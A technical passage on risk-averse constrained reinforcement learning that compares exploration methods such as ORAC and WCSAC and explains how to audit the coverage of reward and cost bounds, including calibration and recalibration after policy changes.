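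*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must limit the average cost of their worst episodes. Its simplest example is a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route costs 2 if a guard is absent and 20 if the guard is present. The long route always costs 4, and the limit is 5.

If the guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short route has an average cost of 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7, which is within the limit. But the worst 5% of episodes all have a guard and cost 20. An agent that must keep the average of its worst 5% below 5 should take the long route.

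An existing risk-averse method, WCSAC, often took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the cost of the long route and not exploring it enough to correct the estimate. Their own method, ORAC, explores with a high estimate of the reward and a low estimate of the cost, so uncertain actions look attractive on both counts. It also adjusts the weight on cost at every step. For example, a learned weight of 3 falls to 2 if the optimistic cost is 1 below the limit and rises to 4 if it is 1 above.

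| Chance of a guard | WCSAC runs that found the long route | ORAC runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 10% | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The difference in each row could be due to chance, but a combined difference as large as 18 successes against 9 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. WCSAC's failures are a severe form of unnecessary caution, because a safe route was available and the agent never learned to use it. A better joint bound would not have helped much, because the agent had too little data about the long route.

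The gains were smaller on harder tasks. In PointGoal1, where a robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, ORAC earned 34.2 and WCSAC 33.8 when both had to limit the average of their worst 50% of episodes. Both met the limit, and the difference in reward is well within the variation between runs. In PointButton1, with the limit again applied to the worst 50%, ORAC earned slightly less (13.9 against 14.2) but met the limit of 10 with an average of 9.6, while WCSAC exceeded it with 11.9. When the limit applied to the worst 25% of episodes in PointButton1, both agents exceeded it, ORAC by more.

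The third test, a simulated building that must stay comfortable during power cuts, shows how much risk aversion can reduce reward. An agent that considered only average cost had a reward of −606, compared with −1,418 for WCSAC and −1,299 for ORAC. ORAC's optimistic exploration recovered about 15% of the difference between WCSAC and the first agent. Much of the remaining difference was necessary for safety, because the first agent's average cost of 773 exceeded the limit of 720, while both risk-averse agents kept even the average of their worst 5% of episodes below the limit.

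ORAC does not guarantee that the agent stays within the limit during training. That is acceptable in a simulator, where wrongly assuming a corridor is safe harms nobody, but a robot among people would need something like SOOPER's fallback. The results therefore support using optimistic cost estimates to collect data, but not to decide whether a policy is safe.

The correlation ρ between the reward and cost estimates could make a large difference to ORAC's exploration rule, which combines reward and cost into a score and adds an optimism bonus for the uncertainty in each. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the multipliers are 1 and cost has a weight of 1, the total bonus is 2. The standard deviation of the score is √(2 − 2ρ), which equals 2 only at ρ = −1. It is 1.41 at ρ = 0 and 0.63 at ρ = +0.8. With a strongly positive ρ, ORAC would therefore explore some policies because of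 uncertainty that mostly cancels out in the score. McCarthy and colleagues train separate reward and cost critics, so they have no natural pairs from which to estimate ρ.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies isolates the effect of the covariance between reward and cost errors. Wachi and colleagues add measurements from trial episodes, Bethell and colleagues change where the agent applies pessimism and refine the cost estimates, and the other methods change how much optimism or pessimism the agent uses. The LAMBDA ablation changed optimism about reward and pessimism about cost together, so it doesn't isolate the effect either.

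In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could train an ensemble of world models and compute each candidate policy's reward and cost returns under every model. One version of the agent would keep each model's reward and cost returns paired, and the other would shuffle the costs between models. Shuffling would remove the correlation between reward and cost without changing their separate bounds. Both versions would use the same data, candidate policies, confidence level and cost limit.

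Both versions should first reject any policy whose upper cost bound exceeds the limit, and they would reject the same ones. They could then rank the rest by a lower bound on R − λC, or use the uncertainty in this score to decide where to explore. Any systematic difference in reward or harm would then come from the covariance.

The test should include both signs of ρ, because keeping the pairs would raise the lower bound on the score if ρ is positive and reduce it if ρ is negative. The two versions of the two-state building, with and without extra parcels in a crowd, would provide both signs without changing the transitions.

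A third version of the agent should estimate the correlation ρ from a small data set, since multi-output GPs can get even its sign wrong. If the agent does well with the true ρ but not with an estimated one, the problem is the estimate rather than the use of the covariance.

The researchers would also need more runs than usual. With five independent runs per version, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about twice the standard deviation between runs. With ten runs, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. Starting both versions from the same random seeds and comparing them in pairs would probably help, because much of the variation between runs would then affect both versions equally.

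## Checking whether a pair of bounds is too wide or too narrow

Engineers can apply every formula correctly and still get bounds that are too wide or too narrow, because the formulas rely on standard errors and models that may be wrong. Someone other than the builder can check the bounds by comparing them with accurately measured returns.

### The two-by-two audit

1. The auditor collects policies or tasks that resemble those the agent will face and that the builders did not use to train the agent or set the bounds.
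2. For each case, the builders compute both bounds from as much data as they would have in practice. They hand over the bounds before anyone reveals the measured returns.
3. The auditor measures each case's reward and cost returns with far more data.
4. The auditor records whether each bound held.

The third step takes many shifts. If the builders average 25 shifts of the delivery robot, their cost estimate has a standard error of 1. If the auditor averages only 100, the "true" cost has a standard error of 0.5, and a sound 95% bound will appear to hold about 93% of the time. With 2,500 shifts this problem almost disappears, but 200 cases would then take 500,000 shifts. Most teams would have to run the main audit in a simulator, where the true returns are easy to compute, and a smaller one on real robots to catch the simulator's errors.

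Suppose an audit of 200 cases with two 95% bounds gives this table.

| | Cost bound held | Cost bound failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward bound held | 181 | 8 | 189 |
| Reward bound failed | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Total | 190 | 10 | 200 |

The reward bound held in 189 of 200 cases (94.5%) and the cost bound in 95%. Both held in 90.5% of cases, which is the joint coverage, and both failed in 1%. The standard error of a coverage near 95% is √(0.95 × 0.05/200), or about 1.5 percentage points, so each bound looks sound on its own. But the pair would fail an audit if the builders had claimed 95% joint coverage.

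Smaller audits are much less precise. *PERRY* (2025), a method for estimating a policy's value with the help of auxiliary data, reports the coverage of its 95% intervals over 50 repetitions, so the standard error of that coverage is about 3 points. Precision also falls when cases share data. If the 200 policies come in 20 groups, and all the estimates in a group rely on the same logs and err together, the audit effectively has only 20 independent cases and the standard error is nearly 5 points.

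### How many failures are too many

Bank supervisors run a similar audit. Banks compute a daily limit that their trading losses should exceed only 1% of the time, and supervisors count the failures, or days when losses exceed the limit, over 250 days. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why no single cutoff works. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more failures, they would wrongly reject 10.8% of accurate models and still accept 12.8% of models whose true coverage is 97% instead of 99%. The guidance therefore has a green zone for up to four failures, an amber zone for five to nine, in which the bank should provide more information, and a red zone for ten or more.

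By the same rules, a 95% bound tested on 200 cases would enter the amber zone at 15 failures and the red zone at 23. A bound that holds only 90% of the time would still be in the green zone in about 9% of audits. The Basel zones do not penalise a bank whose limits almost never fail. The robot's engineers also want to avoid making it too cautious, so they should investigate if a bound fails four times or fewer, which happens in only 2.6% of audits when the bound does hold 95% of the time.

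The next table adds two audits with clear problems.

| Audit | Both held | Only reward failed | Only cost failed | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound bounds | 181 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Timid cost bound | 190 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Overconfident cost bound | 165 | 8 | 25 | 2 |

In the second audit, the cost bound failed once. A 95% bound of the correct width would fail this rarely in only about one audit in 2,500. We would expect this result if the engineers used a standard error of 1.5 when the true one was 1. To see whether this matters, the auditor should count the policies whose measured cost was within the limit but whose upper bound was above it, and check how many of them would have passed with a bound of the correct width.

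In the third audit, the cost bound failed 27 times, which could happen if the engineers used a standard error of 1 when the true value was 1.5. Joint coverage was 82.5%, below the 90% that two valid 95% bounds guarantee. The builders should correct the cost bound before they consider ρ, because the reward bound is sound and the two bounds rarely failed together.

### Why 200 cases say little about double failures

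If two 95% bounds fail independently, both will fail in an average of 0.5 cases out of 200. The first audit found two double failures, but independent bounds would produce two or more in 9% of audits of this size. The exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.12% to 3.6%, which includes both the 0.25% expected under independence and the 2.5% expected at ρ = −0.8. Even if the audit had found no double failures, the 95% upper bound on their rate would be 1.5%. If the true rate were 0.25%, the auditor would need about 4,000 cases to expect ten double failures.

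The auditor can learn more about ρ by computing the correlation between the reward and cost errors, because this uses all 200 pairs and has a standard error of at most about 0.07. However, this correlation describes ordinary errors, and the most extreme errors may be correlated differently.

### Does the decision depend on ρ?

Before spending money on a better estimate of ρ, the engineers should recompute the decision at both ends of the interval for ρ and at zero, a common default in software. For the original robot, 30 paired episodes gave an interval of −0.17 to 0.52, so they should recompute the decision at −0.17, 0 and 0.52.

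| Requirement | ρ = −0.17 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at most 6 | 5.64, passes | 5.64, passes | 5.64, passes |
| Reward minus cost at least 3 | 3.48, passes | 3.67, passes | 4.39, passes |
| Reward minus cost at least 4 | 3.48, fails | 3.67, fails | 4.39, passes |

For the first two requirements, the engineers can stop measuring ρ. For the third, the robot passes only if ρ is above about 0.26, and their data don't show whether it is. They can reject the robot or collect more pairs, but they should not choose a value of ρ just because it lets the robot pass.

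### Comparing width with actual error

Counting failures ignores how far each estimate was from the truth. To use this information, the auditor can divide each error by its stated standard error. If the stated standard errors are right, the results should have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. A standard deviation of 0.67 would mean the stated standard errors are about 50% too large. A mean far from 0 would indicate a bias, such as one caused by a corridor missing from the logs. With 200 cases and normal errors, the standard deviation is accurate to about 5%, so this check often detects a wrong width sooner than counting failures.

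Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) report enough detail for this comparison in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*. They trained GPs with different kernels on the same data to learn the part of a simulated system that a linear model misses.

| Kernel | Typical error | Average stated standard deviation | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
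| Squared exponential | 0.228 | 0.043 | 34.0% |
| Matérn 5/2 | 0.375 | 0.117 | 74.5% |
| Matérn 3/2 | 0.843 | 0.087 | 27.0% |

The squared exponential kernel made the most accurate predictions of the three, but its typical error was more than five times its stated uncertainty. Choosing a kernel by accuracy alone would have meant using one whose 95% intervals missed the true value two times in three. The ranking also changed with the system. On a simulated process with three water tanks, the Matérn 3/2 kernel covered at least 99.9% of the test points for every tank, while the squared exponential covered only 54.3% for one tank.

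In one experiment, the controller broke no limits in any of its 12 rounds, although coverage in the first three was 37%. The absence of accidents would therefore not have revealed that the intervals were too narrow. Tonini and colleagues recommend checking coverage regularly and widening the intervals by a correction factor, fitted on held-out data, until they reach 95% coverage. They do not allow a factor below 1, so the correction cannot narrow intervals that are too wide.

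### Auditing the policies the agent would choose

The agent tends to choose policies whose estimation errors make them look better than they are, so the auditor should repeat the table for those policies alone. Suppose the agent would have deployed 40 of the 200 policies in the first audit, and 7 of the 10 cost failures were among them. The cost bound then held for only 82.5% of the chosen policies, despite its 95% coverage overall. A bound with 95% coverage on the chosen policies would fail at least 7 times in 40 only about 0.3% of the time. The auditor must fix the selection rule in advance, because a search through many subgroups would eventually find a bad one by chance.

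The auditor should also count how many of the chosen policies exceeded the cost limit. A bound of 5.64 fails if the true cost is 5.8, but the policy is still safe under a limit of 6.

### GP bounds that failed their audit

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) ran a large audit of this kind on SafeOpt, a safe optimisation method based on GPs. They tested it on 100 random functions, with 10,000 runs for each. A run tried up to 20 settings and counted as unsafe if any of them fell below the safety threshold. The proven multiplier requires an upper limit on the function's norm, a measure of its complexity, and the true norm was 10. In the table, performance is the share of the possible improvement over the safety threshold that the method achieved.

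| Multiplier | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
| Proven formula, norm set to 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| Proven formula, norm set to 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Proven formula, norm set to 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

The formula's guarantee allowed a failure rate of up to 1% on each function. With the norm set too low, the average rate across functions was still within this limit, but 13.38% of the runs on one function were unsafe. An auditor who looked only at the average would have missed this. For the same reason, a robot's auditor should split the results by building or type of task.

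With the correct norm, none of a million runs was unsafe, although the formula allowed 1%, and nearly a third of the runs never started. So a bound can be wider than necessary even when its assumptions are correct. Overestimating the norm made this problem much worse. Reward and safety were the same function in these experiments, so the failures were unrelated to ρ.

Fiedler and colleagues' remedy, LoSBO, replaces the norm with a limit L on how quickly the function can change and a limit E on the measurement noise. A new setting counts as safe if

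measured value − E − L × distance from the measured setting ≥ safety threshold.

LoSBO had no unsafe runs, almost always started, and reached 90.9% performance. However, the researchers calculated L from the true functions, which engineers do not know in practice. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm, and proposes estimating the norm from data instead.

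### When old audits stop applying

An audit applies to the policies and surroundings in which the auditor collected the data, so it can mislead badly after the policy changes. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car that planned its route around a region meant to contain a pedestrian's path 90% of the time. They had calibrated the region with conformal prediction on a pedestrian who ignored the car. Once the pedestrian reacted to the car, coverage fell to nearly zero. The old safety margin was about 0.54, while the methods that kept their coverage settled at about 0.78.

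Recalibrating after each new plan was not enough, because the next plan changed the pedestrian's behaviour again. Coverage still fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only when the plans stopped changing much. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore use

next margin = margin from the latest data + β × change in the plan,

where β limits how strongly the pedestrian can react. In a second test, with simulated drones, the margin started at 8 metres. The first data suggested that 1.31 metres would do, but the method cut the margin only to 3.82 metres, and to about 1 metre after five updates. The other drones hardly reacted to changes of policy in that test, and even the methods without this allowance avoided collisions. Passing an audit after one update is thus weak evidence about the next.

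Recalibrating also takes data. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) recalibrates after every update, and its formula needs at least 600 new runs to give 95% confidence in a 95% bound. An exact calculation needs only 59, so the convenient formula is again more cautious than necessary. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that some adaptive methods guarantee coverage only as a long-run average, so the auditor should make a separate table for the period just after each update.

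The surroundings can change even if the policy does not. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) reports that SafeOpt kept treating its starting point as safe after that point had become unsafe. The paper's method subtracts an allowance for change at every step. In a simulated gas compressor station, it wrongly classed 73.9% fewer settings as safe but also found 40% less of the truly safe region.

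The method in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) instead checks for measurements that differ too much from the GP's predictions. When it finds one, it discards the old data, returns to a backup controller and starts again. This avoids constant extra caution, but the vehicle has to survive the measurement that reveals the change.

### Symptoms, causes and repairs

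| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% bound fails 4 times or fewer in 200 cases | Standard error or multiplier too large | Estimate the errors again and use the multiplier that the statement needs |
| A 95% bound fails 15 times or more | Standard error too small, shifts wrongly treated as independent, or unsuitable kernel | Resample whole days, change the model or widen the bound using held-out data |
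| Each bound holds 95% of the time, but the pair misses a 95% joint target | No correction for two bounds | Use Bonferroni or a calibrated box |
| The bounds fail together more often than independence predicts | Negative ρ, or a shared fault in some rounds of data | Look for the common cause and use stricter bounds if double failures are especially harmful |
| Errors are mostly in one direction | Missing situations or unfinished shifts | Collect the missing data or correct the model |
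| Coverage is good overall but poor for chosen policies | Selection | Test the chosen policy on fresh data |
| Coverage is good on old cases but poor on recent ones | The policy or its surroundings changed | Return to a safe policy and recalibrate |
| The decision changes within the interval for ρ | Too few pairs | Use the least favourable ρ or collect more pairs |

After any repair, the auditor needs new cases, because the builders have now used the old ones to adjust the bounds.
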